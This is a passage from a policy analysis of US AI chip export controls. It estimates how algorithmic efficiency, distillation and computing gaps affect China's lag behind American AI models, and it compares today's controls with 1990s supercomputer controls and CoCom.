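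| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.1 | $1.8 million | 740 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | $1.1 million | 450 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | $220,000 | 90 |
| MIRI, followers only | 20 | $20,000 | 8 |

Ho and colleagues' full range, from 1 to 50, would put the cost anywhere between $8 million and about $3,200.

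The last column is the most troubling for export controls. Today the job takes about 3,250 H100s, an order large enough that vendors and officials have some chance of noticing it, but 90 H100s would fit in a dozen eight-chip servers. The November 2026 rule on rented chips, which sets a limit of about 760 H100s, would also be easy to get around. Most 2026 Claude models needed less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Two years of sixfold annual gains would shrink a run of that size to 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 760 H100s could finish in about three and a half months.

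### What a follower has to add

The calculation covers only a final training run that works the first time. Before that run, a developer tests many ideas in smaller runs, and most of the ideas fail. Kaplan therefore still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies also use computing to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how experiments limit progress:

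$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{computing}^{0.45}$$

A company with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing for experiments would progress at 35 percent of the rival's speed (0.1<sup>0.45</sup>). The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows why controls can slow a company even if it has enough chips for its final training run.

A follower can avoid many experiments if others publish what worked. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that leading companies may keep their best methods and data secret, which would slow everyone else's gains. Training data is also expensive, and a count of computing operations doesn't include what companies spend on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion in a year.

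Using a model also takes computing. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so running it has used as much computing as training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and 100 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, that takes 90 days. Some efficiency gains increase the computing needed to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computing would have, but these models use far more computing for each answer.

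In other ways, the calculation overstates how hard the follower's job is. Ho and colleagues deliberately left distilled models out of their data, but a follower has no reason to avoid distillation. Some followers don't need to train anything, because when a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can download the model and run it.

### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known case of a cheap Chinese model. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, that comes to:

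$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

At the same rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have cost DeepSeek about $17 million, so the $14 million in the example is realistic for a skilled team.

Many people took the $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project, although, according to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and experiments. People similarly misread the $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave as the cost of R1, the reasoning model it built from V3. That figure covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Training both models cost about $5.9 million in total.

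SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the cost of the V3 training run. Most of that shouldn't count toward V3, because the same servers run finished models and support other research. But if even a twentieth of it should, V3 cost $80 million, or 14 times the cost of the run alone. DeepSeek's savings were real, and its engineers achieved them partly by working around the H800's slow interconnect. They also had a large stock of Nvidia chips to test what worked.

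### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating the work that produced them. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only one next word at each point. A company that rents access to a competitor's model usually sees only the finished answers, so it collects many of them and trains its own model on them.

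The reduction in computing can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the computing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked answers. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek gave it large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

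If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which one H100 could perform in just over three weeks for about $1,100. However, Alibaba had already pre-trained Qwen on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,500 times as much computing. Distillation can add skills to a good model cheaply, but only after someone has paid to train that model.

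Chip controls don't stop distillation, because the developer of the student model needs only the teacher model's answers. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

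An unnamed American official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons. If the official is right, American companies could slow their Chinese competitors by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk to train their own models, but if the other two are right, Chinese developers would keep most of their gains even after losing all access to American models.

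The efficiency research gives some support to the second view. Ho and colleagues still found sixfold yearly gains after excluding the distilled models, and DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links between chips don't depend on another model's answers. But companies rarely admit to distilling a competitor's model, so some of the models that Ho and colleagues kept may also have been distilled.

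## Fixed capabilities and a moving frontier

The Stanford team's first premise was that some vital problems need fast computers. In the 1990s, this stopped being true for one military job after another, as computers that export controls could not effectively restrict became fast enough to do them. If the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling several-fold a year, such computers will also become sufficient for every capability AI has today, and much faster than they did for those military jobs.

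Whether efficiency gains defeat the AI chip controls depends on the controls' aim. Efficiency gains steadily undermine an absolute aim, which is to keep a rival from having a particular capability at all, such as a model that can break into well-defended computers. They do less harm to a relative aim, which is to keep the rival's best models worse than one's own, because the leader benefits from the gains too.

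The American government has had both absolute and relative aims. The weapons and surveillance systems that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited in 2023 mostly suggest an absolute aim. Police who want to recognize faces in a crowd, for example, need software that is good enough and gain little from having the best in the world. By the 1970s, the United States had the relative aim of staying a technological generation ahead of the Soviet Union. Hacking involves both, because attackers need only beat the defenses in place, but defenders can use AI to improve those defenses.

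### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who gains when training becomes cheaper. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware determines how many operations that buys, and algorithms determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *f<sub>h</sub>* converts dollars into operations, and *f<sub>a</sub>* converts operations into performance, *p*. Both improve over time, so the investment needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment also buys more performance over time, which they call the performance effect.

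Suppose one developer spends $100 million on each model and another spends $10 million, and efficiency rises tenfold in two years. The smaller developer can then match the larger one's original model, but the larger one can now train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. Big spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else gets them later.

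The leader's advantage disappears if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one would add little, and anyone can now match the leader. But in direct contests, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can decide who wins. A government that expects AI to matter mostly in direct contests has a stronger reason to aim for a lead over rivals.

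The example also assumes that spending stays constant and that both developers get every improvement at once. But leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also publish less than they used to. However, a follower can steal a leading model's parameters, or download them if the developer has released them. Pilz and colleagues point out that a release is irreversible.

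### How a computing gap becomes a time lag

Pilz and colleagues give no estimate of how far behind a follower will be, but a simple calculation does. If the leader has *R* times as much computing as the follower, and efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where:

$$g^t = R \qquad t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

The table applies this to three of the efficiency estimates from the research on algorithms, leaving out hardware improvement.

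| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with a threefold computing gap | Lag with a tenfold computing gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 13 months | 28 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 20 | 4 months | 9 months |

With a constant tenfold gap in computing, the follower's lag gets shorter as efficiency growth speeds up, but the gap in model quality stays the same. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, ten times as much computing is worth 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points, whatever the rate of efficiency growth. That is over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When progress is fast, the follower reaches the leader's old level sooner, but the leader is also improving faster.

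The real lag will be longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret, and shorter if the follower can distill the leader's models.

### The gap in late 2026

The best public evidence on Chinese AI comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of an open-weight model's parameters a publicly available closed model first scored as well. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

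Other researchers have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, including eight whose questions developers can't see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives an overall judgment of how far American companies lead Chinese ones.

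| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its open release | 2 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
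| Barry | Hacking skills | 6–7 |
| Hoover Institution | American and Chinese companies | 6–9 |

The private tests are probably the better guide to how models do on unfamiliar work, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen. All these figures also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

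Factors other than a lack of chips also hold back open-weight developers. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, was about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Moonshot.

The gap in computing power is much wider than these lags suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what became available in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 10 percent of the computing power but 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip is about half as fast as everyone else's. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

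At a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a sevenfold gap should produce a lag of 13 months. Working backward from the measured lags gives a much smaller gap:

$$6^{4/12} \approx 1.8 \qquad 6^{9/12} \approx 3.8$$

Chinese developers are therefore doing about as well as if they had between a quarter and a half of the leaders' computing power for training. Distillation could explain part of the difference. Another reason is that no company puts a whole country's chips into one model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing projects.

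*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a similar point when the controls were newer. Harithas argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one Chinese company to match the leading American models, even if it has fewer chips than the United States. The short lags of 2026 suggest that several Chinese companies have nearly enough chips, although none has caught up.

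### What Moonshot stands to lose

A lag is shortest on the day a new model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime. The lag therefore depends as much on how often a company can release a major model as on how good each one is.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power outside China. If a company is always two months behind the frontier on release day and releases a model every six months, its lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve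 months, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight.

China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's, since another Chinese company could release a good model in the meantime. Moonshot can also improve a model between major releases. It launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the upgraded K3.1 Pro in October. The November rule on rented chips may not cut Moonshot off completely, because data centers can still apply for licenses or provide Chinese customers with smaller amounts of computing.

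Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. According to one of The Business Times' sources, better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and the new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, based on a model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design makes it perform as well as models about three or four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, the shortage of computing is producing an efficiency gain that weakens chip controls.

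### Hacking as a fixed capability

Moonshot's progress in hacking shows how quickly an absolute aim can fail. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An official could reasonably have concluded from those results that the controls were keeping a dangerous capability out of reach.

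Three months later, Moonshot published results from its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material left in | 90.5% |

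Moonshot's test differs from the governments' test, so the 81 percent doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro has overtaken the American models of July. Moonshot says the best closed models are still ahead. But on Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the same underlying model as K3, with much more computing used for the training that follows pre-training. Moonshot therefore didn't need to repeat pre-training, which is the most expensive part of the work.

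Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models can do. This raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. For users outside China, who can download the model, such restraint by developers may offer more protection than any limit on chips.

Running the downloaded model takes few chips by the standards of the controls. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each. They would fit in the memory of 38 H100s, so five eight-chip servers would be enough. Vendors and officials have little chance of tracking every group of five servers.

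It is less clear whether Moonshot reached this level despite the controls or by evading them. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, better enforcement might have delayed K3.1 Pro, but it probably would not have prevented a similar model a year or two later.

A delay can still be useful. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the lag is as long as Barry estimates, defenders would have six or seven months to do this, provided that software makers and their customers act on what the models find. That lead serves an absolute aim for a while, because the capability does less harm if it arrives after the flaws are fixed.

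Better models offer less hope of defense in biology, because even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Some biological models also take so little computing to train that chip controls can't affect them. An early version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. A single H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed could perform that many in three days.

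### What a larger number of chips still buys

A follower that matches the leader's model nine months late may still have only a ninth as many chips to run it on. Waiting doesn't change this ratio, because both sides benefit when models become cheaper to run. Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) argued that China would probably match American models that year, but that total computing capacity was the real American advantage. China didn't fully catch up in 2025 or 2026, but the argument about capacity doesn't depend on that forecast. It has become more important as companies have begun to use AI models as workers.

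Parrack describes two ways a country can gain an advantage from having more chips. It can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, which speeds up the development of better AI. It can also run more AI workers throughout its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

Tadepalli's formula for research progress shows how much automation could change. With equally good human researchers on both sides, a country with a ninth of the computing progresses at 37 percent of the leader's speed. If AI systems did all the research, the amount of labor would also depend on computing:

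$$\text{progress} \propto \text{computing}^{0.55} \times \text{computing}^{0.45} = \text{computing}$$

The follower's speed would then fall to 11 percent. This is an extreme case, because people still do part of the research, and a follower can save effort by copying what the leader discovers. But it suggests that the same gap in chips will slow China down more as AI takes over more of the research.

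Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. If five American companies split nine units of computing equally, each would have 1.8 units. A single Chinese project with all of China's one unit would have a little over half as much as each of them, a much smaller handicap than nine to one. CSIS expected the Chinese government to pool chips this way. So far, though, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba compete with one another much as the American companies do.

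Harithas also expected the advantage to grow, because a single leading model might need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips. That part of the argument has weakened, since Kaplan's figures for the Claude models of 2026 imply training runs that tens of thousands of H100s could finish in three months. The case for a computing lead now depends more on experiments and on running models than on the size of the largest training run.

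China's weaker chips are also less of a handicap for running models than for other AI work. A country with fewer chips can still reserve them for its highest priorities, such as intelligence work, and let ordinary customers wait. The controls would then slow China's economy more than its intelligence work.

### Whether controls pay only if transformative AI is near

Export controls cost American companies sales and encourage Chinese companies to replace them. Some writers think the controls are worthwhile only if AI will soon transform the economy and the balance of military power. The most extreme change would come from superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at every intellectual task.

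Brookings recounts a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article in which Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that much depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is within reach and China is racing toward it, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them, because other countries could not quickly imitate such a system. A delay of even a few years might then give the leader a permanent advantage.

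Brookings accepted that reasoning in February 2026 but thought AI was leveling off. It argued that larger models were bringing only modest improvements, that the leading models had become interchangeable, and that future gains would come from useful applications. On that view, strict controls mainly give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, so President Trump was right to loosen them.

AI kept improving through the year, contrary to the claim that it had leveled off. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic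 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude, working with one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis that same month. The problem had been open since 1859.

By Brookings' own logic, this evidence strengthens the case for strict controls, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Fast progress also makes each month of lead worth more. At METR's rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, and one nine months ahead, 5.7 times as long.

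Sullivan and Feldman's argument also has a weak point. They expected superintelligence to be hard to imitate quickly, but Chinese companies have so far imitated each generation of American models within months. A lead that short is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo, such as automating its own research to extend the lead. The computing gap would help with that, which is why Parrack emphasizes it so heavily.

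Brookings also cited Z.AI's GLM-5 as a capable coding model built entirely with Chinese chips. Nine months later, the company's next flagship model faced a further delay because of American limits on overseas computing. Chinese chips may be good enough for some models, but Z.AI evidently still wants American ones.

A computing lead might still last and matter even if AI levels off. If every country had equally good models, as Brookings expected, countries would still differ in how many copies they could run, and those running more could automate more work. But extra copies are worth less once a country has enough for its most valuable jobs, and if AI stopped improving, countries that were behind would have time to build their own chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 could equal at least half of Nvidia's in 2026.

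A lasting lead therefore requires the United States to keep adding chips faster than China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, thinks the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need real revenue from AI to keep investing. Wang points out that American companies can earn far more than Chinese ones, and that the revenue and the chips attract many of the best engineers, including researchers from China. Export controls can help preserve that advantage by limiting what Chinese companies have to sell, but they can't create the customers American companies need to pay for new data centers.

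## Keeping the rules current: allies, industry and revisions

Governments have to keep revising export rules for computing because chips improve. If they revise too slowly, exporters need licenses for ordinary products, or buyers find useful machines that no rule covers. The United States also needs help from other governments, because foreign companies make some of the products it wants to control. Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if officials neglect it, trade it away or can't get allies to adopt it.

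### Late reviews and a reluctant partner

In the 1990s the government tended to put off reviewing its computer controls until industry pressure had built up, according to *Building on the Basics*. The Commerce Department first proposed a definition of a supercomputer in December 1988. In January 1990 it revised the proposal and promised annual reviews. It settled on 195 MTOPS in June 1991, and the next change came 32 months later.

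The agreement with Japan was part of the difficulty. From 1991 each government had 30 days to review the other's license applications. The two governments also consulted before every supercomputer export to a country that raised security concerns, according to a White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). This kept American and Japanese companies from undercutting each other, but it also gave each government a say in the other's revisions. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500, which became the limit in February 1994.

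The dispute returned in 1995, when American officials wanted a much larger increase. Odessey (1995), in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, reports that American computer companies accused Japan of stalling to protect its own manufacturers. Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article, urged Japan to refuse, arguing that faster machines would help China's nuclear program. It cited a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan gave way. In December, American officials announced that the talks had succeeded but wouldn't say whether Japan had accepted the new limits.

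CoCom had closed by then. Its members could block one another's sales, but after the Cold War they no longer agreed on which countries to control. Odessey reports that 28 countries, including Russia, Hungary, Poland and other former targets, negotiated its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States wanted members to consult before shipping sensitive goods. Instead, members report certain sales twice a year and most refusals within 60 days. No member can veto another's sale, and the agreement names no target country.

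The loss of the veto probably weakened the computer controls less than cheap processors did. GAO found in 1998 that Japan, Germany and Britain, the other countries with significant manufacturers, still had controls similar to America's. Wassenaar has become a bigger problem since relations with Russia broke down. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia, one of its 42 members, has obstructed updates to the control lists. The lists include extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but Wassenaar doesn't require members to withhold them from China.

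### What Congress added in 1997

The 1997 law that required notice and inspection of computer sales above 2,000 MTOPS also slowed revisions. To raise the notice threshold, a president had to justify the change to Congress in writing and then wait six months. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become 26 percent faster during that wait.

One of these waits affected Apple's Power Mac G4. President Clinton told Congress in July 1999 that the notice threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, more than twice the speed of the G4 that Apple launched in August. The new threshold didn't take effect until January 2000, so for five months the old one covered a desktop computer that officials had already decided not to control.

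The law had limited success in making presidents explain themselves. GAO concluded that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements, and later found that officials still hadn't said which security interests the controls protected at each level of performance. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that even replacing the outdated MTOPS rating might need congressional approval, because the law itself used that rating.

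### What prompted each AI chip rule

Before 2022, American controls on chip exports to China mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei, and military institutions. Lind and Mastanduno recount that a blacklisted Chinese military university still obtained Intel processors for its supercomputers. Gregory Allen, an analyst they cite, calls that ban completely ineffective against sales through shell companies. The October 2022 rules therefore covered the whole country.

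| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips going to any buyer in China | Military buyers evaded bans on named institutions |
| October 2023 | New limits on chips; licenses for 43 more countries | Chips designed to fit the old limits; suspicious trade through third countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies were building accelerators with foreign memory and tools |
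| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" requiring licenses almost everywhere | Chinese access to chips through other countries |
| April 2025 | Licenses for the H20 | The H20's fast memory and interconnect |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | A new administration's objections |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade talks with China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | President Trump's decision of December 2025 |
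| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies | Chinese companies renting chips abroad |

The first two big revisions to the AI chip controls came 12 and 14 months after the rules before them. In the 1990s the gaps were 32, 23 and 42 months, so officials are now revising the rules much more often. That may still be too slow. Allen complains that Chinese buyers and their suppliers look for loopholes every day, while the US government updates the rules about once a year. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China until the October 2023 revision, and the long warning before the December 2024 rule let Chinese companies stockpile memory.

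Revisions up to January 2025 tightened the AI chip controls, unlike those of the 1990s, when officials kept raising the supercomputer threshold because ordinary computers had passed it. The main AI chip threshold has stayed at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since 2023, and officials added restrictions around it as they found gaps.

In 2025 the US government began loosening the rules for reasons that had little to do with technology. In April it restricted the H20, along with American chip-design software. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on exports of critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno object that controls lose much of their military purpose once a government uses them to bargain.

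### Licensing the H200

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 3.3 times the threshold, but more memory and faster access to it. Officials were able to let China buy it without a new threshold by dropping their presumption that they should refuse. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump's decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

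The arrangement also brings the government money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they do. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it brought in $600 million, about three times the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

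China's government turned out to be the bigger obstacle. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while roughly 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether shipments would resume. Nvidia also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about his private life, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company's sales to China were under heightened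 scrutiny. China's import limits could explain the halt equally well. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### The bills before Congress

Congress is again trying to limit how far a president can loosen the rules. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export control bills to the annual defense bill, and China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats criticized the president's approach to chips again in September, when he met Xi (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first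 time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed to attach the bill to the defense bill. Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, deals with checking where chips are.

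A ban written into law would be harder to trade away in a negotiation than a licensing policy, but also harder to correct, as the 1997 law was. The time limit in the AI Overwatch Act reduces that risk, because Congress would have to reconsider the ban after Nvidia had moved on to newer chips. However, the ban would not cover the H200, the chip Washington has been approving.

### Losses from technology and losses by choice

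One can separate the two kinds of loss by asking whether a buyer could have got something equivalent if the United States had refused to sell. By 1999, a buyer clearly could have found an equivalent to a 2,500-MTOPS computer, since thousands of similar machines were in use around the world. Refusing a sale would have done little to hinder the buyer.

Officials also gave up some control in the 1990s by choice. They set the 1996 threshold for civilian buyers above the lower bound of controllability, and so gave up control of the machines in between a year or two before they had to. GAO found that computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But faster processors would soon have forced most of these changes anyway.

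The largest recent losses in AI chip controls came from policy choices, since Chinese factories couldn't have supplied a substitute for 600,000 H200s. Measured by arithmetic speed, those chips equal about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and nine-tenths of its estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. A single licensing policy could therefore have let in about as much computing power as several years of smuggling if Beijing hadn't kept most of the chips out.

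A government can reverse such a choice until the chips arrive. Nvidia's halt stopped a flow of chips worth $2.4 billion a quarter, whereas no single company could have stopped the spread of fast workstations in 1998. But the government cannot recover chips already delivered, which will keep working for years.

Allowing the H200 sales isn't necessarily a mistake. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and take customers from Huawei. Beijing's import limits are some of the best evidence for this argument, since Chinese officials are evidently worried about the same effects. But Chinese AI companies wanted the chips enough to order them despite the limits, so the sales would also have strengthened the companies that the controls are meant to slow down.

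### What CoCom can teach

Lind and Mastanduno argue, based on CoCom's history, that control lists keep growing, that a determined rival gets the technology anyway, and that the effort damages alliances.

CoCom was meant to cover only goods of real military importance. In its early years it banned typewriters, according to ChinaTalk, and in the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls spread this widely partly because civilian factories can help an army and politicians don't want to look weak. When trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment appeared in the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, equipment that had seemed harmless became a scandal. A longer list means more license applications to process and gives more foreign companies a reason to cheat.

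The AI chip rules followed this pattern until January 2025. Since then the government has both added and removed restrictions, sometimes within the same year. Lind and Mastanduno expected the list to grow further under Trump, so the H200 decision counts against their forecast. The diffusion rule fits their argument better, since it extended licensing to most of the world and lasted only four months.

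A CIA official told Congress in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union had acquired. The Defense Department later calculated that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. If chip performance doubles every two years, that lead fell from a factor of at least 32 to a factor of 4 to 8.

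ChinaTalk holds that CoCom worked, but it also emphasizes how badly the Soviet Union used the technology it obtained. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno agree about the waste but doubt that CoCom added much to the West's lead. ChinaTalk also warns that CoCom struggled under nearly ideal conditions and that expectations for today's controls should be modest.

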